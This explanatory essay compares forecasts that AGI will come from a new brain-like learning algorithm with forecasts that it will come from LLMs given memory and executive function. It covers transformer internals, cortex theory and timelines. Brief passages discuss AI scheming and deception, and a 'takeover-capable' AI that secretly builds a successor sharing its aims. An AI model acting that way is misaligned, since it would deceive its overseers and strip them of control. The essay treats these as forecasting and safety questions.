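# Brain-like AGI versus LLM-based AGI: can cognitive neuroscience predict the form of transformative AI?

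## Transformers, brains and the question of what AGI will look like

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans can do, including long projects without human help. The human brain already has that range, so forecasters keep asking whether knowing how humans think tells us what kind of system transformative AI will be. Transformative AI is AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, whatever its design. The main competing evidence comes from existing AI systems, above all large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a web of simple numerical units with adjustable connections. Its makers train it first to predict text, and then usually with feedback and reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward.

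The form AGI takes also affects when it might arrive and what it would take to build. If AGI turns out to be a bigger and better-trained LLM, LLM trends are a reasonable guide to its date, and only firms with enormous data centers can make it. If it runs on a learning algorithm nobody has found yet, those trends may be irrelevant. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects a new algorithm, guesses in *Foom & Doom 1* that AGI is "probably 5–25 years" away. He thinks that once the algorithm exists, tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford to train it.

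As of December 2026, AI can already do much of what the definition of AGI requires. Models work as agents that use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps, and they often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there. They have also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The part of the definition still in dispute is "long projects without human help". Byrnes's test in *Foom & Doom 1* is whether an AI can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human intervention, which is a far bigger project than a day of programming.

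### Three uses of the brain in forecasting

People bring the brain into these forecasts for three purposes, and an argument can be sound for one of them and useless for another.

The least controversial lesson from the brain is that general intelligence is possible. Byrnes points out that humans invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design, though none of these has much to do with life on the African savannah. Some algorithm can therefore do this, and a fairly small genome is enough to build the brain that runs it. Scott Alexander, who forecasts from LLM trends, argues similarly in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is a neural network and is generally intelligent. But this doesn't show that AGI has to work like the brain, and engineers might get there first by a quite different route.

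Others use the brain as a guide to design. In *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025) propose adding three features of their preferred theory of the brain that current models lack: a tight link between action and prediction, a hierarchy of parts that combine into wholes, and episodic memory, the memory of particular events. Their argument is weakest where it moves from "the brain does this with that part" to "a machine needs that part". Seth Herd, who spent about 23 years building neural network models of human thought, is concerned with function, so he doesn't need the parts to match. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, he likens a searchable store of an LLM's past inputs and outputs to human episodic memory, although a database works very differently from the brain tissue that supports memory in people.

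Researchers can also use the brain to estimate how much compute and data a machine will need, by estimating how much calculation a brain performs or how much experience a person takes in and assuming the machine will need something similar. Byrnes's guess that a single consumer gaming GPU could train a human-level system from scratch is an estimate of this kind, and it assumes that the machine's algorithm is about as efficient as the brain's. Today's LLMs learn less efficiently from text than people do. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its largest 2026 model on 33 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words), according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 190,000 years to read that much.

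### One sentence through a transformer

Most LLMs are transformers, a network design from 2017. The sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" is a good example for showing how one works, because *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, processed it. The sizes below are for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose maker published them.

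First, software cuts the sentence into about ten tokens from a fixed vocabulary (roughly 128,000 entries for DeepSeek). Each token becomes a vector, a list of 7,168 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of 61 layers, and each layer does two things. Its attention part moves information between positions in the text: for each position it computes a "query", compares this with a "key" for every earlier position, and copies in more from the positions that match best. Its feed-forward part then works on each position separately. Both parts add their result to the vector that came in, which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes as

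$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector at one position after layer $\ell$. (DeepSeek-V4 carries four such vectors side by side and mixes them between layers, but the basic picture survives.) After the last layer $L$, the network rescales the vector, an operation called layer normalization (LN), and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$ to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

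$$p(\text{next token}) = \operatorname{softmax}(W_U \, \mathrm{LN}(h_L))$$

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) explains that attention can only reach backward, so only the final position has access to the whole sentence. Here that position is the word "is", and the prediction comes from there. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence with "Austin". A forward pass is one such run, from the input to a single next token.

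To test whether the model worked out that Dallas is in Texas or had just memorised the phrase, Lindsey and colleagues built a stand-in for the network. In it, 30 million "features", many of them matching recognisable concepts, replace the neurons of the feed-forward layers. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to make "Austin" more likely. There was also a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When the team suppressed the Dallas features in the real model, it named other state capitals, and when they swapped the Texas features for California ones, it answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used Texas as a middle step, but it reveals little about how common such steps are, since the method gave the team satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

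Information moves through the layers in one direction, so the output of layer 50 cannot change what layer 10 did with the same token. It can affect later tokens, but only from layer 51 upward, unless the model first outputs it as text. The serial depth, the number of computing steps that must happen one after another, therefore has a fixed limit for each token. Looped transformers, which run some layers several times, loosen this limit. To write more than one token, the system appends each new token, such as "Austin", to the input and runs the network again until the answer is complete.

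A machine working this way can still look ahead. When Haiku was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, and that altering them changed how the second line ended. They found planned words of this sort in about half the poems they examined.

### Where the abilities come from

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another, which are learned in training rather than programmed by hand. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion to process any one token, because each layer uses just six of its 384 "expert" sub-networks, plus one more that always runs. In pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next token, and after each batch of text an algorithm adjusts the weights so that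 the network would have given the actual next tokens a higher probability.

After this initial training, LLMs are trained further. For *DeepSeek-V4*, the company trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, first on good examples and then by reinforcement learning. It then trained a single model to imitate them all.

An earlier DeepSeek system, R1-Zero, shows most clearly what reinforcement learning can add. DeepSeek gave this pretrained model no worked examples of reasoning. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the rewards as simple rules that check whether the final answer matches, the code runs, and the output is in the right format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that self-checking and reflection "appeared to emerge organically" during training.

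The model does this checking in a chain of thought, the intermediate text it writes before its answer. Researchers first got models to write such text by asking them to think step by step. Reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning to make the text useful. Each written step goes back in at the first layer, so the model can build on it with another full pass through the network. Chain of thought is the main way around the limit that information only moves forward through the layers in a single pass.

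An LLM's weights do not change in ordinary use. Anything a user tells the model goes into its context window, the text it can draw on at one time, and is lost when that text is removed unless an outside program saves it. DeepSeek-V4's window holds a million tokens. Comparing every token with every earlier one would take a great deal of computation at that length, so the model compresses each group of 4 tokens (128 in other layers) into one entry and keeps only the latest 128 tokens in full. Even a very long window does not amount to continual learning, the lasting acquisition of new knowledge and skills while a system is in use.

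### The parts of the brain that matter here

The brain has no such split between training and use. Its synapses, the connections between neurons, keep changing throughout life, in the same tissue used for perceiving and thinking.

Most of the argument is about the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain that handles vision, language, planning and much else. *Foom & Doom 1* describes it as some 100 million repeating units, each with six or so layers of cells. Byrnes believes it starts out more or less random and learns nearly everything, and Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* likewise compares the newborn cortex to an untrained neural network. One argument for this is that the genome is too small to list the brain's synapses one by one. *The case for Claude and ChatGPT having subjective experiences* notes that the human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, while an adult brain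 has about 100 trillion synapses. But a small set of genetic rules can still lay down a lot of useful structure, and we can't tell how much from these numbers.

Beneath the cortex, the hippocampus is central to forming memories of particular events, and the basal ganglia help select actions and learn from reward. The hypothalamus and brainstem control hunger, temperature, reflexes and basic drives. In the third part of *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. The first learns from scratch and makes up more than 90 percent of the brain by volume, including the cortex, the hippocampus and most of the basal ganglia. The second, the hypothalamus and brainstem, mostly follows rules set by evolution and steers the first by sending it reward and other training signals. A mouse, for instance, apparently has a brainstem circuit that detects a bird overhead and connects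 directly to one for running away, so it doesn't have to learn to flee through mistakes that could kill it.

Byrnes divides the brain by what learns and what doesn't, and makes no claim about which part is newer. He admits that his division resembles the old "triune brain" theory, in which evolution stacked mammalian layers on top of a reptilian one. He calls that theory rubbish, since the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all three supposed layers.

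The cortex's language network and feedback connections also matter. The language network is a set of frontal and temporal areas, usually in the left hemisphere, that respond selectively to language. Researchers have compared its activity with activity inside LLMs, using measures called brain scores. Rao and colleagues write that when one cortical area sends signals forward to another, the second area also has a connection back to the first. In their theory, predictive coding, the backward connections carry predictions and the forward ones carry errors. The errors correct the brain's current guess within moments and, more slowly, adjust the synapses. An LLM in pretraining also learns from prediction errors, but a standard transformer uses no backward connections during a forward pass. It keeps track of the past by keeping earlier tokens available, whereas the brain relies on recurrence, feeding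 its own activity back into the same circuits.

### System 1 and System 2

Psychologists distinguish between System 1, which is fast, automatic thinking such as recognising a face, and System 2, which is slow, effortful, step-by-step thinking such as working through a tax form. Daniel Kahneman made these labels famous, and AI researchers have applied them to LLMs. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that people often portray LLMs as "System 1 thinkers" and describes reasoning models as attempts to give them System 2.

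Psychologists dispute how sharp the division is. System 1 is supposed to be fast, effortless, unconscious and uncontrolled, but these features often don't occur together. An experienced driver, for example, changes gear effortlessly but deliberately. Some researchers prefer to speak of a continuum. The division is similarly unclear in AI. If a single forward pass is System 1, it should not reason in steps, yet the model completed the Dallas sentence through the intermediate step of Texas without writing anything down.

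### The three positions

Many prominent people doubt that bigger LLMs will be enough to reach AGI. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the publication Transformer, quotes Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, ruling out human-level AI from scaling LLMs alone, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever saying that the field is back in an "age of research". But doubting LLMs doesn't commit anyone to copying the brain, and views divide differently on that question.

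Byrnes expects brain-like AGI, his term for AGI that works by the same main learning and control algorithms as the human brain, and he thinks LLMs will never become it. Herd compares current LLMs to people with no episodic memory and very little capacity for planning and self-control, and thinks adding the missing systems could turn LLMs into AGI. Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that extrapolating from LLM scaling gives the best forecast even if AGI needs a new design, because the new design may come soon and would probably continue progress from where LLMs had stopped.

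## The view that AGI will use a new, brain-like learning algorithm

Byrnes trained as a physicist and is now a research fellow at the Astera Institute. He thinks LLMs will never become AGI, whatever anyone adds to them, and that AGI will instead use an algorithm that the human brain already runs but nobody yet understands. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he estimates that more than 95 percent of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think LLMs are on a smooth path to superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than humans in practically every field.

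Byrnes still held this view at the end of 2026. In *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2026), dated 4 December, he repeated that the "secret sauce" of human intelligence is a big, fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, and that this algorithm is different from LLMs and more powerful. He copied the passage from his previous yearly review with minor updates.

### From the cortex to a "simple(ish) core of intelligence"

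Byrnes thinks the algorithm behind human achievements runs in the cortex, and that all parts of the cortex use more or less the same learning method.

For readers who doubt that, he argues from the whole brain, whose design fits in a small genome but was enough for humans to develop science and build rockets. Little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, so the human advantage can't consist of thousands of separate adaptations. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", a compact way of learning that turns experience in any field into competence in it, and that LLMs lack this core.

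Byrnes takes this generality further than most AI forecasters do. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, and he expects a single AGI design to do the same, so he thinks neither people nor AI will have to do research to make robots useful. Many economists expect people to have to do that research, while forecasters who expect AGI from LLMs think AI will do it.

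The human brain shows that at least one very powerful learning algorithm exists, but not how to build it. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the cortex's six or so layers do. If one of them were correct and complete, somebody could run it as a simulation that would see, talk and found companies. Existing simulations are toy models, so AI researchers have yet to discover this algorithm.

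The argument from the cortex gives much weaker support to the claim that LLMs cannot reach AGI. "One simple learning algorithm that starts from random weights and ends up with many abilities" also describes a transformer. Byrnes himself notes that transformers can learn to produce text, images, music or robot movements, depending on their training data. The cortex is therefore evidence for a second way to build AGI, but it leaves open whether LLMs can also get there. In *Foom & Doom 1* he states that LLMs will not scale to superintelligence, "not soon, not ever", and adds that he won't argue for this there. The reasons he does give concern imitation and continual learning.

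### How uniform is the cortex?

According to *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, the second part of Byrnes's *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (revised January 2026), uniformity means in practice that a researcher who understood one area of the six-layered cortex really well would be well on the way to understanding every other area. Byrnes accepts that the areas differ. Some parts have three layers and a few have more than six, the cells vary in shape, and the long-distance wiring is plainly not random. He cites a 2016 map that distinguishes 180 areas.

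He compares these differences to the settings of a single program. His best evidence is that a series of intermediate forms connects three-layered cortex to six-layered cortex. Two unrelated algorithms couldn't be connected this way, since no chain of useful programs leads from one that sorts lists to one that solves logic puzzles. But an engineer can gradually shrink some of a neural network's layers to nothing and still have a working learner at every stage.

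Uniformity would also support Byrnes's claim that the cortex learns from scratch, meaning that its output is no more useful than random output until it has learned something. If much the same circuit handles sight, movement and language, the differences between regions presumably come from the input each one receives and what it learns.

The evidence from newborns is less clear. Byrnes cites researchers who hold that the cortex does not control a newborn's eyes, head and limbs and gains control slowly over the first year and beyond, but experiments on babies are hard to interpret. Psychologists have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue, because newborns also stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and bursts of music. By three months, a baby has had four million waking seconds in which to learn, so abilities seen at that age may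 not be innate.

Many cognitive scientists reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby think evolution equipped the mind with specialised modules, and other researchers believe evolution in effect pretrained the cortex. Byrnes says he can't tell how many neuroscientists agree with him, because few of them ask which parts of the brain learn from scratch.

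Learning from scratch does not require uniformity. By Byrnes's definition, a cortex with 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms in 50,000 patches would still learn from scratch, though it would be hard to call that a simple core. His fallback argument is that a learning method capable of inventing quantum mechanics has to rely on very general regularities, such as that patterns recur and that things are made of other things, and that such a method should be simple.

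The "settings" can matter a great deal in machine learning. Byrnes points to a 2020 comparison in which transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, improved with compute along different curves. If the arrangement of those 180 areas matters as much to human thought as a transformer's arrangement does to its performance, the core of intelligence contains a lot of detail. Byrnes replies that engineers could copy the details from the neuroscience literature, and that people can do without many of them: infants sometimes recover fully from brain damage, and some people hold down a job without a cerebellum. These cases are good evidence that many individual parts are dispensable, but weaker evidence that the overall arrangement is, since a recovering infant still has most of it.

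### What a small genome limits

Each of the genome's 3 billion base pairs is one of four letters and so carries two bits:

$$3\times10^{9}\ \text{base pairs} \times 2\ \text{bits} = 6\times10^{9}\ \text{bits} \approx 750\ \text{megabytes}$$

The size of the genome limits how much information the inherited instructions can hold, and those instructions must also cover building the liver and the immune system. The cerebellum alone has about 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many combinations. Recording one yes-or-no choice for each cell would take 50 billion bits, about eight times what the genome can hold.

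Byrnes infers that the fine wiring of these cells is random. There is some evidence for this in fruit flies, where cells that seem to do the same job have different connections even in genetically identical flies. If the wiring is random, the next stage can only use the cells' output by learning which mixtures happen to be helpful.

But the genome's 750 megabytes is a lot of space for a design. The code that defines and trains a basic transformer takes up well under one megabyte, so the brain's algorithm could be hundreds of times longer and still fit. Even a short algorithm can be very hard to find, and Byrnes himself must accept this to explain why nobody has found this one.

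The chimpanzee step has a similar gap, since a short stretch of evolution limits the number of changes but a few changes can be important. Wack (2026), in *Beyond scaling*, sorts vertebrate intelligence into four levels (rodent, primate, human and cetacean) and proposes that each has a different architecture for sending feedback through the brain. On this view, the human brain is more than a scaled-up primate brain. Part of Wack's evidence is that the human cortex has a lower density of ion channels, the pores through which neurons produce electrical signals, than predicted by a rule that holds in the other nine mammal species studied. Wack thinks this saves energy for long-distance connections.

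That is peculiar to humans, but the four levels are a theoretical proposal, and Byrnes could count a different energy budget or wiring plan as another change of settings. The short time available does favour a few such changes over many new mechanisms, but it doesn't show how hard those changes will be for engineers to identify.

### A learner and its teacher

Byrnes doesn't think a cortex would be much use by itself. A learning algorithm can learn almost anything, so something has to determine what it learns. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, and a steering subsystem, made up of the hypothalamus and brainstem, which guides the learning.

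*The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in Asterisk, presents this division as the most valuable thing neuroscience can now offer AI. The title plays on the "bitter lesson" of the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who argued in 2019 that simple, general methods with massive compute beat hand-crafted ones. The essay grants that AI researchers have largely mastered network architectures and the rules by which networks learn from errors. According to the essay, however, they have explored the choice of training signals much less, and the brain probably still has surprising things to teach them about it.

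Survival and reproduction would not work as training signals, because an animal would die before it learned anything from them. Evolution has instead produced many intermediate rewards, including rewards for food, warmth, play, exploration and company. These differ by species, so young squirrels attend to acorns and human children to faces and voices, even though the learning parts of their brains have largely the same structure. The steering subsystem needs its own senses to give these rewards at the right moment. For example, the superior colliculus, a mostly innate visual system in the brainstem, can detect motion, faces and threats before the cortex has finished processing the scene.

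A scientist who blunders in front of an admired colleague feels ashamed, but no gene can contain the concept "admired colleague", and no inborn circuit can be wired in advance to the neurons that will come to represent it. Byrnes proposes that the brain links such learned concepts to innate reactions through circuits he calls Thought Assessors, perhaps hundreds or thousands of them, mostly in the striatum. Each learns to predict one response of the steering subsystem, such as goosebumps, crying or flight, from activity elsewhere in the learning subsystem. Connections that improve its predictions persist, and the others weaken.

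His best-developed example is laughter. He believes its inborn trigger is a mild sign of danger when the animal is otherwise safe, which for a baby means tickling or peekaboo. As the child grows, the assessor for laughter learns to recognise more abstract mixtures of danger and safety, such as social awkwardness among friends, and these start to trigger laughter too.

Some biology fits the division. A 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, which the Asterisk essay cites, found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Byrnes would expect this, since a teacher full of species-specific instincts needs more specialised parts than a general learner. The finding weakens the objection that a simple core is hard to square with the brain's "astounding cellular diversity", as Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's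 OK* (2025) describes it. Fruit flies also have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the fly's learning centre, so a brain can at least run many separate training signals at once.

None of this tests the Thought Assessors directly. The essay's author says the theory's details are far from validated and thinks testing it properly would take brain-mapping megaprojects.

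If Byrnes is right, the builders of a brain-like AGI will have to write a steering subsystem, and the AGI's motives will depend on what they write. He expects the learner to use model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system simulates the results of an action before taking it. Such a system would be good at getting what its rewards had taught it to want, which might not include anyone else's welfare. The essay's author hopes that research on human social drives will help designers give AGI kind motives instead of selfish ones, but concedes that Byrnes's model would be of little use for AI safety if large LLMs turn out to be enough for AGI.

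### The company test and the forecasts

Byrnes's test is whether groups of AIs could build a billion-dollar company without outside help. The test makes more sense applied to a brain design than to an individual, since hardly any human would pass it alone but groups of humans have passed it many times. If people were like the AIs of 2025, he writes, they could do narrow parts of the job but would need outside helpers, whom he imagines as angels, to step in repeatedly, assign tasks and keep the project on track.

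Some recent announcements of AGI come with no test. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) records that in September 2026, after the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, NVIDIA's Jensen Huang said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally "we're there". Neither man defined AGI.

Astra's results do challenge Byrnes's view in another respect. He thinks AGI is about being able to figure out what one doesn't yet know, and the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark measures something close to that. It puts an agent into an unfamiliar environment without written instructions, and the agent has to infer the goal and how the environment works. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

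According to a summary posted with *New version of Intro to brain-like AGI safety*, Byrnes's general reply to benchmark scores is that they don't show LLMs' large gaps in long, independent planning. That's a fair reply for the company test, because solving a puzzle environment is very different from running a business for years. Still, we wouldn't expect an LLM to be able to work out the rules of an unfamiliar world if LLMs had none of the core he describes.

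He made his guess of 5 to 25 years in mid-2025, which means roughly 2030 to 2050, and he qualifies it with "who knows". He supports the early end by noting that the field went from the first LLMs in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and that a new paradigm wouldn't have to wait for huge data centers or a large pool of newly trained experts. He doubts that it will take less than five years, given where research stands now.

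Byrnes expects that once a brain-like system does anything that looks impressive and on the way to AGI, reaching superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research. He reads the scenario *AI 2027* as assuming millions of person-years for the same step. He expects the step to take at most two years, and he doesn't rule out a single training run passing both milestones in the same week.

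He reasons from AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. He argues that getting such a program from nothing to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but getting it from there to far beyond any human takes little more. He thinks any missing piece that would keep a brain-like AI from superintelligence would also have kept it from doing impressive intellectual work. Once it can do such work, its makers can add neurons, run it faster and merge what different copies have learned. He expects training to need very little hardware, so he doesn't think a shortage of computers would slow them down. He thinks superintelligence will most likely appear before anyone has put the new kind of AI on the market.

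### Why has nobody found it yet?

AI companies have spent billions of dollars looking for better methods, so they should have found a much better one by now if it were within reach. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much profit at stake. But he lists exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, which he thinks could all have come many years earlier.

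He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still open in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize. A proof was found with AI in November 2026. The example still supports his point that a problem can resist talented people for a very long time, and he had allowed that the answer might look elegant in hindsight. But AI's role in the proof fits the rest of his case much less well.

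His best reply is that if the cortex runs an algorithm nobody understands, then researchers have certainly missed something, however hard they looked. But this doesn't show whether, on computer hardware, the missing algorithm would be vastly better than an LLM or merely different.

### LLMs might get there first, or find the algorithm themselves

Byrnes's main argument for a ceiling on LLMs is that nearly all their power comes from imitating human text. He argues that imitation gives a model strong abilities quickly but leaves no clear way to go much beyond existing human knowledge. Humans don't learn like that. For example, if Alice says something that Bob doesn't understand, Bob says "huh?" rather than simply repeating it.

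He also points to Nicaraguan Sign Language and creoles. Children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, whereas an LLM trained on no grammatical text would never produce grammar. The contrast is striking, but the children also had each other and social drives, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the cortex's learning algorithm.

The ceiling looked more plausible in 2025 than it does now, because AI systems have since solved a number of famous open problems whose solutions were not in the training text. Byrnes's best defence is that mathematics is a special case, because software can check a proof and reinforcement learning can reward a correct one, while no comparable check exists for a ten-year business plan. He had already listed reinforcement learning with checkable rewards among the additions that would not overcome the limits of LLMs. He also wrote that he could be wrong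 and that everyone would find out "quite soon".

Even if Byrnes is right about the ceiling on LLMs, LLM agents might discover the new algorithm, making it the next product of AI-driven research. He answers that LLMs will help only in the way that Google and programming libraries do, because he doesn't think they'll get good enough to work as independent researchers. As of December 2026, events have weakened this part of his case the most, since AI now does much of the leading companies' research. He argues more convincingly that even if LLMs do make the discovery, people will still have to live with a new and more dangerous kind of AI, which is the situation he wants to prepare for.

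Others say that a new paradigm would just be another variety of machine learning. Byrnes objects to the word "just" because, unlike Scott Alexander, he expects a sharp break with LLM trends. He expects the new systems to be far more capable with far less compute, and more prone to scheming and deception.

### Could imitation smooth the transition?

A long comment under *Foom & Doom 1* contains the most detailed criticism of the 0-to-30 forecast. Without assuming that LLMs will reach AGI, the commenter argues that researchers will have a poor version of a brain-like algorithm before they have a good one, and will combine it with LLMs or also train it on human data. It will therefore become useful earlier, at a lower level of ability, and on a big cluster of machines. The commenter expects this to happen more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

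A simple core also doesn't guarantee rapid development. The commenter suggests that a 30-page guide could convey the core of a modern LLM, yet LLMs took many years of research to reach their current state.

The commenter also turns the AlphaZero example around. Chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the human range. Even for AlphaZero, the climb from a skilled player (2 standard deviations above the median) to strongly superhuman play (about 7.5) would take some 30 to 300 times more compute. For AI in general, at the point where it matches top humans, the commenter expects about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in compute. If that rate held for the whole climb of 5.5 standard deviations, the increase would be

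$$10^{5.5/1.2} \approx 40{,}000$$

which is a lot of hardware to find at short notice.

Byrnes replied in the same discussion that mixing in imitation would hurt. A module that made Alice automatically repeat what Bob says would make it harder for her to understand him. Predicting what Bob would say, which Byrnes considers different from imitation, would help her. He also expects a system that contains such imitation to end up no better than an LLM. His forecast excludes systems at that level because it only covers the period between AI doing impressive things that LLMs can't do and superintelligence.

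The last move protects the forecast but makes it harder to test. The starting point rises as LLMs improve, so a slow, visible climb by brain-like systems to the level of the best LLMs would not count against him. The commenter replies to the first point that people do learn a great deal from other people's behaviour, and that calling this imitation or prediction hardly matters as long as human data make the early versions better.

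Byrnes argues that anyone who expects a gradual transition needs a bottleneck that would let the new AI do impressive work but hold it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of research. He can't think of one, and he says developers who got stuck could turn to some 100,000 existing papers on the details of the brain. The commenter proposes efficiency as the bottleneck, because the first version to match top human experts might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and removing that excess could take years. Nobody has a working brain-like system on which to test this, but the commenter's assumption is closer to how chess programs, Go programs and LLMs developed.

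### LeCun and the brain-inspired laboratories

According to the Asterisk essay, Yann LeCun's alternative to LLMs overlaps substantially with Byrnes's picture of the brain. LeCun's design, set out in a 2022 position paper, centres on a world model, a network that learns to predict how a situation will develop, in abstract terms rather than pixel by pixel. The system plans by trying out actions in this model and choosing those with the lowest predicted cost. A fixed module that plays the role of pain and hunger supplies part of the cost, and another module learns to predict future costs. These two modules correspond closely to Byrnes's steering subsystem and Thought Assessors.

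LeCun and Byrnes reach this design from different directions. LeCun is an engineer who takes ideas from animals and trains his world models with standard deep learning methods. His programme doesn't depend on Byrnes's claims that the cortex is uniform and its algorithm compact. The two also disagree about safety. LeCun believes that well-chosen objectives will keep such machines under control, while Byrnes thinks nobody knows how to choose them.

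Byrnes counts Jeff Hawkins, who founded the brain-research company Numenta, and Dileep George, who also builds cortex-inspired AI, among the researchers who would probably accept most of his account of learning from scratch. Hawkins's Thousand Brains Project applies the idea of a uniform cortex literally, building software from repeated learning modules modelled on cortical columns. But Byrnes doubts the "old brain, new brain" story of evolution that Hawkins and George attach to learning from scratch.

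He disagrees with them much more sharply about whether to do the work at all. In *Foom & Doom 1* he calls research aimed at a more powerful successor to LLMs the most dangerous kind of AI research, and he hopes that those trying to decode the cortex will keep failing until someone knows how to make the result safe. He complains that such researchers present their work as a contribution to safety, using words like "controllability" and "robustness", and he thinks they sincerely believe it.

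Seth Herd draws a different conclusion from the same neuroscience. In *My research agenda and work*, he argues that LLMs with the systems they lack added are the most likely route to AI capable of taking control of the future. He grants that Byrnes's "brain in a box" could still overtake them, because the LLM approach has its own limitations.

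## The view that language models need only the missing parts of human cognition

Herd agrees with Byrnes that today's LLMs lack something important, but he thinks the missing things are fairly ordinary and that companies are already adding them. In *My research agenda and work* (June 2026), he estimates a 50 to 90 percent chance that the first "takeover-capable" AI will be an LLM with extra human-like abilities. He uses the term for an AI that could seize control from humans, even if only by secretly building a successor that shares its aims. An AGI wouldn't necessarily be able to do that, so his estimate isn't quite a forecast about AGI.

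The abilities Herd has in mind are lasting memory, executive function and metacognition. Executive function means keeping a goal in view, planning how to reach it and deciding what to think about next. Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, as when someone senses that a sum is too large and checks it. He expects the combination to let an AI work on long projects by itself.

In 2023 Herd called such a system a language model cognitive architecture. Psychologists had long used "cognitive architecture" for computer models of the whole mind, with separate parts for functions such as memory and attention. Herd's version has an LLM at the centre and ordinary software around it, called a scaffold, that passes it notes, goals and the results of its actions.

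Like Herd, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Chandra Sripada sees a resemblance between LLMs and people, which he argues for in an interview, Preposterous Universe's *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins* (2026). But Herd's view also depends on the added parts being enough.

### How the brain remembers and thinks in sequence

Herd's account of memory begins with the old problem of catastrophic forgetting. A neural network that learns a new fact quickly has to change its weights a lot, which overwrites things it already knew. The brain avoids this by having the hippocampus record events quickly while the cortex learns slowly. The hippocampus later replays the important events, and the cortex gradually absorbs them as general knowledge. Herd blames the same replay for much of people's trauma and excessive fear. People also forget a great deal, which he thinks is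 why LLMs recall detail so much better than humans do.

His other main subject was how a brain whose neurons all work at once thinks one thing after another. Part of his answer is that the neurons representing a thought tire and others take over. The previous pattern of activity determines which ones, so each thought tends to lead to a related one. This produces a train of thought but doesn't steer it. Herd thinks the brain steers it using a rough copy of the system that selects movements. On this view, deciding to double-check a sum is a small action, chosen in much the same way as reaching for a cup. Herd grants that a machine could do complex thinking quite differently, but he believes LLMs have ended up with the same basic strategy.

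In *Large Language Models and the Reverse Turing Test* (2023), the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski compared a loop in the brain to the way a transformer feeds each new token back into its input. The cortex sends signals to the basal ganglia, which influence the cortex in turn through a relay called the thalamus. Animals use this loop to learn and produce sequences of movements, and Sejnowski suggested that the loop through the prefrontal cortex produces sequences of thoughts.

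The two loops have the same outline but feed back different things. A transformer gets back the text it has written. The basal ganglia mostly hold back or release activity that the cortex has already prepared, and they learn which activity to release from dopamine signals about reward. An LLM has no separate part that learns to choose, since software draws the next token from the softmax probabilities. Reinforcement learning makes useful steps more likely, but by changing the same weights that generate them.

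### What companies have already added

By mid-2026, according to *My research agenda and work*, coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex kept notes and lists of subgoals. OpenClaw, another agent program, had a memory that could be searched by meaning. The developer Manton Reece (2026) wrote that LLM memory is "almost indistinguishable from learning", in reply to the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who defines AGI as AI that learns continuously and says current LLMs don't.

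Reece's Codex memory folder held 7 megabytes of small text files. At about six characters a word, that is over a million words, probably too many to fit in even a million-token context window. So the system has to pick out the right notes at the right time, which is a separate skill that a large store doesn't guarantee.

Herd calls his correspondences rough. They look like this, with the state of deployed systems in late 2026:

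| Brain function | Proposed AI counterpart | In deployed systems? |
|---|---|---|
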